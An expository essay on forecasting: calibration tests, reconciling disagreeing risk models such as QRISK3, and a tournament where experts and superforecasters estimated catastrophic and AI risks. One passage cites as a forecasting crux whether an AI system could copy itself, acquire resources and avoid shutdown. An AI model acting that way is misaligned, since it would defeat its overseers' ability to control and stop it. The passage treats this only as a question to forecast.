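Foster and Hart state the benefit precisely in their 2026 paper. If someone acts on calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities, then over a long record no other fixed rule for turning those forecasts into actions would have done noticeably better, for any decision with bounded stakes. This is true even for someone who follows the constant forecaster in the alternating weather, because the forecast is the same every day and any fixed rule would therefore choose the same action every day.

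### Testing forecasters against each other

Another forecaster's numbers can show what a forecaster should have known, which the forecaster's own record can't. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) have several forecasters announce their probabilities simultaneously each day, and then everyone sees all the numbers and the outcome. The tester groups the days by the combination of forecasts. A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* if, on the days with each combination, it rains at the rate that this forecaster gave.

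Suppose that on 200 days one forecaster says 40% and another says 30%. It rained on only one fraction of those 200 days. If the fraction is 40%, the second forecaster fails, if it is 30%, the first fails, and if it is 35%, both do. The same is true of every combination in which the numbers differ. *Two forecasters who are both exactly cross-calibrated on the same list of questions gave the same probability to every question.*

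Feinberg and Stewart's own version runs for ever and lets forecasters name a band of probabilities, such as 30% to 40%. Two forecasters who both pass must then name the same band or neighbouring ones on all but finitely many days. Dawid's theorem about unending sequences reaches a similar conclusion, but it requires checking every set of days that a program can pick, whereas Feinberg and Stewart's test uses the other forecaster's forecasts to choose which days to check.

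Feinberg and Stewart call a forecaster a *true expert* if it knows the probability of rain each day given everything that has happened so far. They prove that a true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. A false expert tested beside a true one can no longer pass just by hedging against past errors. It must be close to the true probabilities on all but finitely many days. For any method the false expert uses, the processes under which it has a positive chance of passing form a negligible set.

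"Negligible" has the same topological meaning here as in Belot's argument about Bayesian forecasters, and it calls for the same caution. Someone who always says 50% will pass if the weather really is a fair coin, which the theorem counts among the exceptions. But the theorem does rule out any method that works whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra found such a method for the case of a single forecaster.

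When none of the forecasters is a true expert, one can still pass if it knows how the others choose their forecasts. All of them can pass if they coordinate their random draws. For instance, they could run the same calibration method with the same coin tosses, and would then agree every day while knowing nothing. Feinberg and Stewart show that if the forecasters draw independently, no two can both pass a stricter version of the test, except on a negligible set of weather sequences.

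The stricter version assigns each boundary to only one of the two bands it separates, so it fails some true experts. If the chance of rain rises towards 10% without ever reaching it, an expert will correctly say "below 10%" every day. But the long-run frequency of rain will be exactly 10%, which belongs to the next band.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a different test, which multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and selects the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on odd days and 20% on even days. One forecaster knows this and the other always says 50%. Both are calibrated in the long run. If the more likely outcome happens on 16 of the first 20 days, the first forecaster's product is 47 times the second's. A tester who started with no preference should then be 98% sure that the first is the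 expert.

Feinberg and Stewart point out that this test works within a fixed number of days that doesn't depend on the false expert's method, while their cross-calibration test may take any finite time. But this test assumes that one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities. If neither does, it will still select one of them.

### When a forecaster fails without making a mistake

Ann and Ben don't fit these assumptions because they have private evidence. Each sees one of two switches and forecasts whether both are on, whereas Feinberg and Stewart's forecasters all see the same history.

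Both forecasters fail cross-calibration, because the event always happens when both say 50% and never when only one does. Yet each gave the right probability for what they saw, and neither could have used the other's forecast because they announced at the same time.

Their failure shows that the two numbers together contain information that neither forecaster has used. If they exchange forecasts and revise them, both pass.

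The test of Al-Najjar and Weinstein would be misleading here. Whenever exactly one switch is on, the forecaster whose switch is off gives probability 1 to what happens and the other gives 1/2, so the product for the one whose switch is off doubles relative to the other's. After 100 rounds it would not be unusual for one to be ahead by seven doublings, or 128 to 1. The tester would feel sure of having found the expert, even though Ann and Ben are equally good and neither is an expert in the required sense.

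Cross-calibration therefore guarantees agreement, but only because it is a stricter condition than calibration. A forecaster who fails it may have misjudged the evidence or may have lacked evidence that the other forecaster had.

### Gaining calibration without losing refinement

A method like Foster's guarantees calibration, but a forecaster who uses it has to ignore any real knowledge of the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration and still use that knowledge. "Calibeating" means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the whole calibration part of that score.

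The simplest procedure is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If the forecaster says 90% today, and it rained on 70% of the earlier days with a 90% forecast, the corrected forecast is 70%. Anyone could make this correction once the record is complete. Foster and Hart prove that making it day by day, without knowing the future, works almost as well on any sequence of weather, even if the frequencies keep drifting.

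The cost of not knowing the future is small. If the forecaster uses k different numbers, then after t days the corrected Brier score exceeds the refinement part of the original score by at most

k(ln t + 1)/t.

This limit falls to a quarter if the forecaster replaces the plain frequency with the number of wet days plus a half, divided by the number of days plus one. No procedure can guarantee an excess that shrinks at a faster rate.

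In the town with the barometer, the forecaster who overstated the chance of rain at low pressure had a Brier score of 0.17. If the weather keeps the same proportions for 1,000 days, the corrected forecasts will score at most 0.154.

The procedure also works for several forecasters at once, using the past frequency on days with the same combination of forecasts. A listener can therefore pool forecasts without knowing what they are based on. After 1,000 rounds with Ann and Ben, the listener's Brier score will be at most 0.008, compared with 0.125 for either of them alone. But each added forecaster multiplies the number of combinations. Two forecasters who each use eleven numbers have 121 combinations, and the limit on the excess is still 0.03 after 10,000 days.

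The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, so someone could keep correcting them forever. Foster and Hart avoid this endless correction with a randomized procedure that cancels errors separately within each group of days on which the original forecaster gave the same number. Its forecasts are calibrated to within an arbitrarily small error and are at least as refined as the original ones.

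These results all use squared error, and the 2026 paper examines which of them hold under other proper scoring rules. Calibration carries over to every bounded rule, but a forecaster who beats another under squared error may not do so under a different rule. In Foster and Hart's example, one forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on five others. Another says 50% on six days, 0% on two and 100% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first does very slightly better under the spherical rule, another standard proper scoring rule.

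The simple procedure's guarantee holds under any rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but it can fail badly when a decision flips at a threshold. Suppose the weather goes dry, wet, dry, wet, and the original forecaster always says 50%. A listener who bets on rain whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and on dry weather otherwise, wins half the time. The corrected forecast is the past frequency of rain, which is exactly 50% before every dry day and just under 50% before every wet one. A listener who bets by the same rule on the corrected forecasts loses every time.

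The randomized procedure avoids this because it is calibrated on each combination of its own number and the original forecaster's. This is the cross-calibration condition, though here only the procedure has to meet it. Foster and Hart prove that such a procedure keeps its advantage under every bounded proper scoring rule at once. In the long run, someone who hears both numbers can do no better than to act on the procedure's number alone, apart from the same small error.

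## Two risk models that score the same people differently

Doctors in the UK use a formula called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years and to help decide whether to prescribe statins. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, asked whether other models would give the same patients the same risks. They used the records of 3.6 million people aged 25 to 84 who were registered at 391 general practices in England between 1998 and 2018. None had a history of cardiovascular disease or an earlier statin prescription.

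Li and colleagues compared 19 models, of which 12 were families of machine-learning models and seven were statistical models, including QRISK3. All but one used the same 22 facts about each patient, such as age, smoking history and blood pressure. The team fitted its own models on three quarters of the patients and compared all 19 on the rest.

Overall, the models did about equally well. Each had a Brier score of about 0.03 and a *C statistic* of about 0.87. The C statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later falls ill than to one who doesn't. But the models often gave the same patient different risks. The table shows the risks that four of them gave to patients whose QRISK3 risk was between 9.5% and 10.5%.

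| Model | Risks for the same patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.2% to 5.8% |
| Random forest, from one software package | 2.9% to 9.2% |
| Random forest, from another package | 3.1% to 9.3% |
| Neural network | 2.4% to 7.2% |

QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Switching to another model would move 57.8% of them, about 129,000 people, below the threshold. It would also move 13.6% of the other 691,664 patients above it.

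Such differences barely affect the overall scores. Suppose 10% of a group of patients fall ill and a model gives every patient a 5% risk. Its Brier score is 0.0925, compared with 0.09 for a model that gives every patient 10%. The C statistic depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk would not change it. Li and colleagues point out that a model could have a perfect C statistic while giving just over 50% to everyone who falls ill and exactly 50% to everyone else.

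Part of the disagreement is miscalibration. For 95% of patients, the neural network's risk was between 23.2 points below QRISK3's and 0.1 points above it. Two models calibrated on the same patients have the same average forecast, so these two can't both be calibrated unless the network gave the other 5% far higher risks than QRISK3 did. Many patients leave their practice or die before the ten years are up. Li and colleagues found that the logistic and machine-learning models counted these patients as having stayed healthy, which made the models' risks too low.

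The study is therefore not a clean example of disagreement between calibrated models, but miscalibration doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When the team used only patients with complete records, the predicted risks changed in size but varied just as much between models. Different software packages running the same algorithm also gave the same patients different risks. A related English study, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found that individual risks changed considerably with the choice of variables, the treatment of missing data and whether a model allowed for the trend in disease over time. It estimated that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model, and the usual overall measures of model performance did not reveal the problem.

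These studies used older models, but the problem remains. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe how the same kind of model can give a person different risk estimates when it is built from different samples of the same population. They simulated this by estimating the risks of nine people from one useful predictor and ten useless ones. With small samples, the plausible estimates for one person could run from 0% to 100%. The range narrowed as the sample grew from 50 people to 5,000.

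Several models can do about equally well overall but give the same person different predictions. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect".

### Why one person's probability is hard to define

If one model gives a patient a 10% risk and another gives 4%, which is right for that patient? In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Suppose Sam smokes and runs every day. In a set of invented records, 2% of smokers his age died within a year, and 0.4% of daily runners did. Only three men in the records did both, and all survived. Sam belongs to all three groups, so his estimated risk is 2%, 0.4% or 0%, depending on which group is used.

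This is the *reference class problem*. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that it affects every interpretation of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* applies his argument to medicine and discusses what a doctor could mean by telling a patient they have a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years.

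A common remedy is to choose a few characteristics, such as age, sex, smoking and exercise, and use the death rate among people who match Sam on all of them. Dawid calls the result an "individualized risk" and considers it extremely useful in practice. But this risk depends on which characteristics we choose and may ignore other things we know about Sam.

Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle down as we add more characteristics, and checking would be difficult because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss has this problem, since the probability of heads might become 0% or 100% if we knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air.

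We could instead imagine the same person going through the same situation many times. Dawid's example is Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose each result affects Karl's confidence and makes him more likely to get the same result again. We can model this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. After each draw, we put the ball back and add another of the same colour.

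Over many draws, the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Before the first draw, the sensible probability of red is still 50%. Karl's long-run pass rate depends partly on how his early exams happen to go, so it is not the risk he faced at the start. Dawid notes that the same may be true of criminal records, because committing one offence may make further offences more likely.

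A model that gives everyone a number is *multicalibrated* if its average matches the actual rate in every group on a chosen list. Two multicalibrated models can still disagree. For example, two models might predict whether exactly one of Ann and Ben's two switches is on. One always gives 50%. The other uses the state of both switches and gives 0% or 100%. Both have the correct average when switch 1 is on, when it is off, when switch 2 is on and when it is off, but they differ by 50 percentage points every time. Dawid's limit result rules out such disagreement only over an infinite sequence.

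### Using a disagreement to find an error

Roth and colleagues accept that data cannot determine one person's probability. But they show that two models need not disagree about many people, because we can use the cases where they disagree to find out which model is wrong. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs two settings. The setting ε is the smallest difference that counts as a disagreement, such as 5 percentage points, and α is the share of cases on which we are willing to let the models disagree, such as 5%.

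1. Find the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share α of all cases, stop.
2. Split them into the cases on which the first model is higher and the cases on which the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the rate at which the event actually happened. This gives four errors.
4. Multiply the square of each error by the group's share of all cases, and choose the largest of the four results.
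5. Shift that model's forecasts for that group, all by the same amount, so that their average matches the actual rate. Then go back to step 1.

The split in step 2 is needed because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If each model gives the higher score in half of the cases where they differ, their averages over those cases can be equal, and even correct.

Within one of the two groups, the differences all go the same way, so the models' averages are more than ε apart. The event has only one actual rate in that group, so at least one model's average is wrong by more than ε/2. At least one of the groups also contains at least a share α/2 of all cases. The largest result in step 4 is therefore at least

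(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

This result is exactly how much the correction improves the model's Brier score. Write Δ for the actual rate in the group minus the model's average forecast there. For a case with forecast f and outcome y, the correction changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², which lowers it by

2Δ(y − f) − Δ².

The average of y − f over the group is Δ, so the average improvement is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The Brier score over all cases falls by Δ² times the group's share of the cases. For example, if a model is 5 percentage points too high on average for 40% of patients, the correction lowers its Brier score by 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.001.

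Roth and colleagues round each correction slightly, for a reason given below, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. Brier scores can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is at most

(first model's Brier score + second model's Brier score) × 16/(αε²).

With settings of 5 points and 5%, two models with Brier scores of 0.03 need at most 7,680 corrections, which is not many for a computer. The process can finish much sooner.

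The actual rates have to come from data that neither team used to build its model. Roth and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the desired confidence. Measuring the rate in a single group that contains a share α of the population requires a number proportional to 1/(αε²). If both settings are 0.1, the two formulas give 100,000 and 1,000. If both are 0.05, they give 3.2 million and 8,000. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small, and it is small in that it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models or the amount of information about each person, but a single hospital may still have too few records.

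Rounding makes it possible to use the same data for every correction. Repeatedly correcting a model on the same data normally risks fitting it to chance patterns. But the number of corrections is limited, and rounding limits the possible sizes of each one, so the procedure can produce only a limited number of final models. A large enough sample is likely to represent all of them accurately.

If someone later proposes a third or fourth model, we could run the procedure again with new data each time. Roth and colleagues also describe a way to keep using one set of data. Anyone can challenge a model by naming a group on which it seems to be wrong, and the procedure corrects the model if the group and the error are both large enough. Each correction improves the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited, however many challenges there are. The procedure also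 adds a little random noise to its measurements, which stops people from learning the quirks of the data through repeated challenges. This method needs much more data, in proportion to 1/(α³ε⁶). If α and ε are both 0.1, that is a billion records before other factors.

After reconciliation, the two models also nearly agree on the average risk in any large group. Their averages differ by at most ε + α/p, where p is the group's share of the population. With ε and α both at 1%, the averages differ by at most 3 percentage points for half the population and 11 points for a tenth of it. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the bound is 101 points, so it places no limit on the difference.

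### What the two sides must accept

Model multiplicity still occurs in practice because people usually choose the best model of a fixed kind, such as the best decision tree of a certain depth. Two such trees can be equally accurate but give the same people very different forecasts, and there may be no more accurate tree of that depth. Reconcile avoids this restriction because its corrected models don't have to be trees. Each is the original model plus instructions such as "subtract 4 points if the other model's forecast is more than 5 points lower".

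Each such correction makes a formula harder to explain, and Li and colleagues prefer models that doctors can explain, such as QRISK3. People who insist on a simple formula may have to accept some multiplicity.

Both sides must also accept the same data. In the English records, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients could be followed for the full ten years or until they fell ill. Someone who assumes the other patients stayed healthy will calculate a lower actual rate of illness than someone who allows for their departure. If they run Reconcile separately, each will correct the models towards their own rate. The procedure can show that the neural network and QRISK3 can't both be right about a group of patients, but it doesn't determine how to count the people who moved away.

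### Reconciling the two switches

Ann and Ben each see only one of the two switches and forecast whether both are on. Their forecasts can serve as two models to reconcile. With both settings at 0.1, Reconcile needs two corrections.

| Switches on | Share of cases | Event | Ann and Ben at first | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | always | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
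| only switch 1 | 1/4 | never | 50% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| only switch 2 | 1/4 | never | 0% and 50% | 0% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| neither | 1/4 | never | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Brier scores | | | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.0625 and 0.125 | 0.0625 and 0.0625 |

Ann and Ben disagree in the two middle rows. When only switch 1 is on, Ann's forecast is higher than Ben's and the event never happens, so she is 50 points too high on a quarter of the cases. Correcting this lowers her Brier score by 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.0625. When only switch 2 is on, Ben makes the same error, and correcting it lowers his score by the same amount. Because the two errors are equally large, we could have corrected Ben first.

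Ann and Ben now agree in every case, and each one's Brier score has halved. But when both switches are on, both give 50% to an event that always happens. Reconcile never changes their forecasts in those cases because the two forecasts were the same from the start.

They have also lost their calibration. At first, Ann gave 50% in two kinds of cases, and the event happened in one of them. After her correction, she gives 50% only when both switches are on, and the event then happens every time. *Two models can agree completely, and both can be more accurate than before, without being right or even calibrated.*

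Recalibrating fixes the problem in this case. The corrected forecasts separate the cases perfectly, so the remaining Brier score of 0.0625 is all calibration error. If we replace 50% with the actual frequency, 100%, both models' scores fall to zero. We could also have reached this result directly by correcting each model separately for every combination of the two forecasts, as cross-calibration requires. Roth and colleagues mention this as an alternative to Reconcile that needs a different amount of data.

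Recalibration works only if the forecasts contain the missing information. If the event is "exactly one switch is on", Ann and Ben both forecast 50% every time, so Reconcile stops immediately and recalibration has nothing to correct.

Ann also can't use her corrected model alone, because when switch 1 is on, she needs Ben's forecast to know whether to give 50% or 0%. Two models that use the same patient's record don't have this problem, because a computer can run both.

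### The person about whom the models still differ

Suppose that after reconciliation two models agree to within 1 point on 99% of people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in the other 1%. The models' agreement about almost everyone else doesn't help him.

Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can only guarantee that few people are in his position, which makes it feasible for society to treat those people with more care. A panel of experts could examine each case. If one outcome is clearly better for Kasey, the decision-maker could also give him the benefit of the doubt and use the more favourable forecast. With more data, the 1% can shrink further, though it will never disappear.

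Giving people the benefit of the doubt is easy in parole decisions, where the prisoner would prefer the lower forecast of reoffending. It is harder with statins or preventive surgery, because a patient can be harmed by unnecessary treatment as well as by missing treatment. A panel of experts may not help much either, unless its members know something about Kasey that the models don't.

A small minority could make up much of the remaining 1% on whom the models still differ. Riley and colleagues warn that risk estimates are least certain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics and for groups poorly represented in the original data. Roth and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the population the data came from. If a group is rarer in the data than in the real population, there may be many more people like Kasey than the procedure suggests.

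Riley and colleagues recommend that models report how uncertain each person's risk is. CRASH, a tool for patients with brain injuries, already does this. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. The patients Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted such ranges with their own predictions. One member of a group for people affected by a rare cancer recalled a consultant who gave a patient a 70% chance of surviving, and now doubted how reliable that number was. The same person accepted that some patients would not want the extra information.

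A range like the one from CRASH reflects chance variation in the sample. It doesn't account for the choice of model or variables, so another good model could still give a figure outside it.

### Models that agree without being reconciled

Reconcile requires someone to bring two models together. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where nobody does. Two teams take separate samples from the same population and train models in the same way, without coordinating. The paper measures disagreement by the average squared gap between the two models' predictions.

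They start from the identity for the average of two forecasts, rearranged to give the gap. For yes-or-no events, it is

average squared gap = 2 × (first Brier score + second Brier score − 2 × Brier score of the average).

If two models differ a lot, averaging them would improve the score a lot. So if we can show that even the best model in a somewhat larger class, one that includes their average, would hardly do better than either of them, the two must nearly agree. The average is needed only for the proof, so nobody has to build it.

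One application is *stacking*, in which a team trains k separate models and then finds the best weighted sum of their predictions. Suppose two teams each do this with k models of their own. The average of their two results is a weighted sum of all 2k models, so it can't score better than the best weighted sum of those 2k. Let R(k) be the expected error with k models. Then

expected average squared gap ≤ 4 × (R(k) − R(2k)).

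For example, suppose that stacking 100 models instead of 50 would lower the Brier score from 0.100 to 0.099. Then if two teams each stack 50 models, the expected average squared gap between their predictions is at most 0.004, or a typical gap of about 6 percentage points. Eaton and colleagues construct cases that come as close as we like to this limit, so no tighter general limit of this form is possible.

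A team can therefore estimate how stable its model is without seeing anyone else's. It can use the same procedure as a team that wants accuracy, which is to repeatedly double the number of models, measure the error on new data each time, and stop when doubling no longer reduces the error much.

Without such measurements, the guarantee is weak. If the error lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by 0.0025 or more at most 400 times, so R(k) − R(2k) ≤ 0.0025 must hold for some number of models k up to 2 to the power of 400. The typical gap would then be 10 points or less, but nobody could train that many models. Eaton and colleagues expect the error to level off much sooner in practice.

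Another application is *gradient boosting*, which builds a model step by step, with each step adding a simple model that corrects some of the remaining error. These simple models depend on one another, so the argument for stacking doesn't apply directly. But both teams are approaching the best weighted sum of all the simple models available. After k steps, the average squared gap is at most

32τ²/k + 2 × (sum of the squared step errors of both teams),

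where τ is the total weight in that best sum, and a step error is how far a step falls short of choosing the most useful simple model. If τ is 1 and every step is perfect, 10,000 steps guarantee a typical gap of at most 6 points. But step errors accumulate. If each step falls short by just 0.001, the second term adds 0.04, and the guarantee weakens to about 21 points. More steps therefore help only if the teams also choose each one accurately enough.

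Similar limits apply to neural networks and decision trees. The average of two networks with n internal units is a network with 2n units, since we can run the two side by side. If each team finds a network whose error is within some margin of the best for its size, the average squared gap between their predictions is at most four times the sum of that margin and the amount by which doubling the size lowers the best achievable error. For trees, the average of two trees of a given depth fits in a tree of twice the depth.

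Studies of large neural networks have found that error tends to fall as a power of the network's size, with an exponent usually between 0.05 and 0.5. If so, each doubling in size reduces the limit by 3% to 29%. Eaton and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why 50 large language models in a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt agreed on prediction tasks much more often than they would if their errors were random.

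Here too, agreement doesn't imply accuracy. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which almost every model available for stacking is useless, but one is perfect and teams very rarely draw it. Until a team has drawn enough models to be likely to have the perfect one, adding more hardly improves its score. Two teams with fewer models than that will therefore nearly agree while both are far from the truth.

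These results are consistent with the differences between cardiovascular models. Li and colleagues compared different kinds of model, some of which treated missing patients incorrectly. Eaton and colleagues assume that both teams use the same method and come close to the best result it allows. In Riley and colleagues' simulation, the teams with small samples were far from that best result.

The results also require both models to use the same information about each case. Ann's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.125, and no larger model could improve on them using switch 1 alone. The same is true of Ben's forecasts and switch 2. The average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.125, whereas the limit would be zero if it applied. It doesn't apply because the average of their forecasts depends on both switches, so neither Ann nor Ben could produce it, even with a larger model.

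If both teams could see both switches, flexible enough models would learn to give 100% when both are on and 0% otherwise, so they would agree. Two hospitals that record different facts about their patients are in Ann and Ben's position, and building larger models won't necessarily make their forecasts agree.

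## A tournament in which forecasters discussed catastrophic risks

When two models disagree, correcting one requires checking how often the event happened among the people they disagree about. There is no such record for an event like human extinction, so people who disagree about it can only try to persuade each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, offered people money to do this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

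The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. The rest were *superforecasters*, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had identified in earlier research as unusually accurate on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers spent about six months defining the questions, so that people who gave different numbers would be forecasting the same event. The participants then went through four stages.

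1. Each person gave forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also tried bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast. They needed a basis for rewards other than accuracy because outcomes in this field come too slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained. Participants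 typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to the economist Matt Clancy, who used the forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

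| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

For extinction caused by AI, Karger also gave the medians from the private first stage.

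| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 points | 12 |
| After discussion | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 points | 8 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters ended slightly lower than they began, even though they had heard experts argue for a much higher number. Under Hanson's rule for people with a common prior, they should on average have moved all the way to the number they heard.

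Karger saw some narrowing on extinction from all causes too, but judged that persuasion was "largely a wash". The narrowing on AI is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because the participants spent months talking to each other. News during those months may also have moved the experts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

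Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found their quality uneven. In one type of argument, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one man's opinion, and neither would make further progress.

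### Sceptics and worried experts try again

A longer and better discussion should have helped if thin discussion was the problem. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI for a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity funding the study, and by others in the Effective Altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

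Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason the sceptics had not argued.

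Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Differences over the near future explained little of the disagreement about 2100 either. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

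The reason is partly arithmetical. A forecaster's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Karger said that the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If nothing is found, their forecast should therefore fall only to about 0.09%, and they are 99% sure of that outcome. A finding can matter a great deal to them and still have almost no expected effect on the gap, because they consider it so unlikely.

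The evidence supported the other two explanations better. The two sides disagreed more about timing than about whether things would go badly. Over the next thousand years, the worried group's median probability for a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

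The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

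By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be significant. Members of the public did much worse. But individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

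Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

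Multiplying the probabilities in each column, as in the test that selects the forecaster who gave more probability to what happened, puts the experts ahead by about 65 to 1. This ratio overstates the evidence because all four results came from one trend, faster progress than expected.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

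The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk, and found that every correlation was close to zero and none was significant. With only 38 short-run questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, the institute could have missed a weak link. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### Why a good record doesn't reach the year 2100

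Even if the superforecasters had been perfectly calibrated on all 38 questions, that would not show that their 0.38% estimate for extinction caused by AI is right, or even that the experts' 3% is wrong.

Calibration can't support this step, because a track record includes only questions with known outcomes. A forecaster with a perfect record on every resolved question could put the probability of extinction at 0.38%, 3% or 90% without changing that record.

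In the first table, the experts' median is higher for every risk on which the groups clearly differ. If that pattern continued over a long list of similar questions, the two groups' averages would differ, and at most one group could be calibrated, because calibrated forecasters share an average. But there is no such list, because extinction by 2100 will either happen once or not at all.

Waiting until 2100 won't do much to settle the disagreement. If AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that it wouldn't, and the experts gave 97%. If extinction doesn't happen, someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'. If there were 100 independent events with the same two forecasts and none happened, the odds would be 14 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

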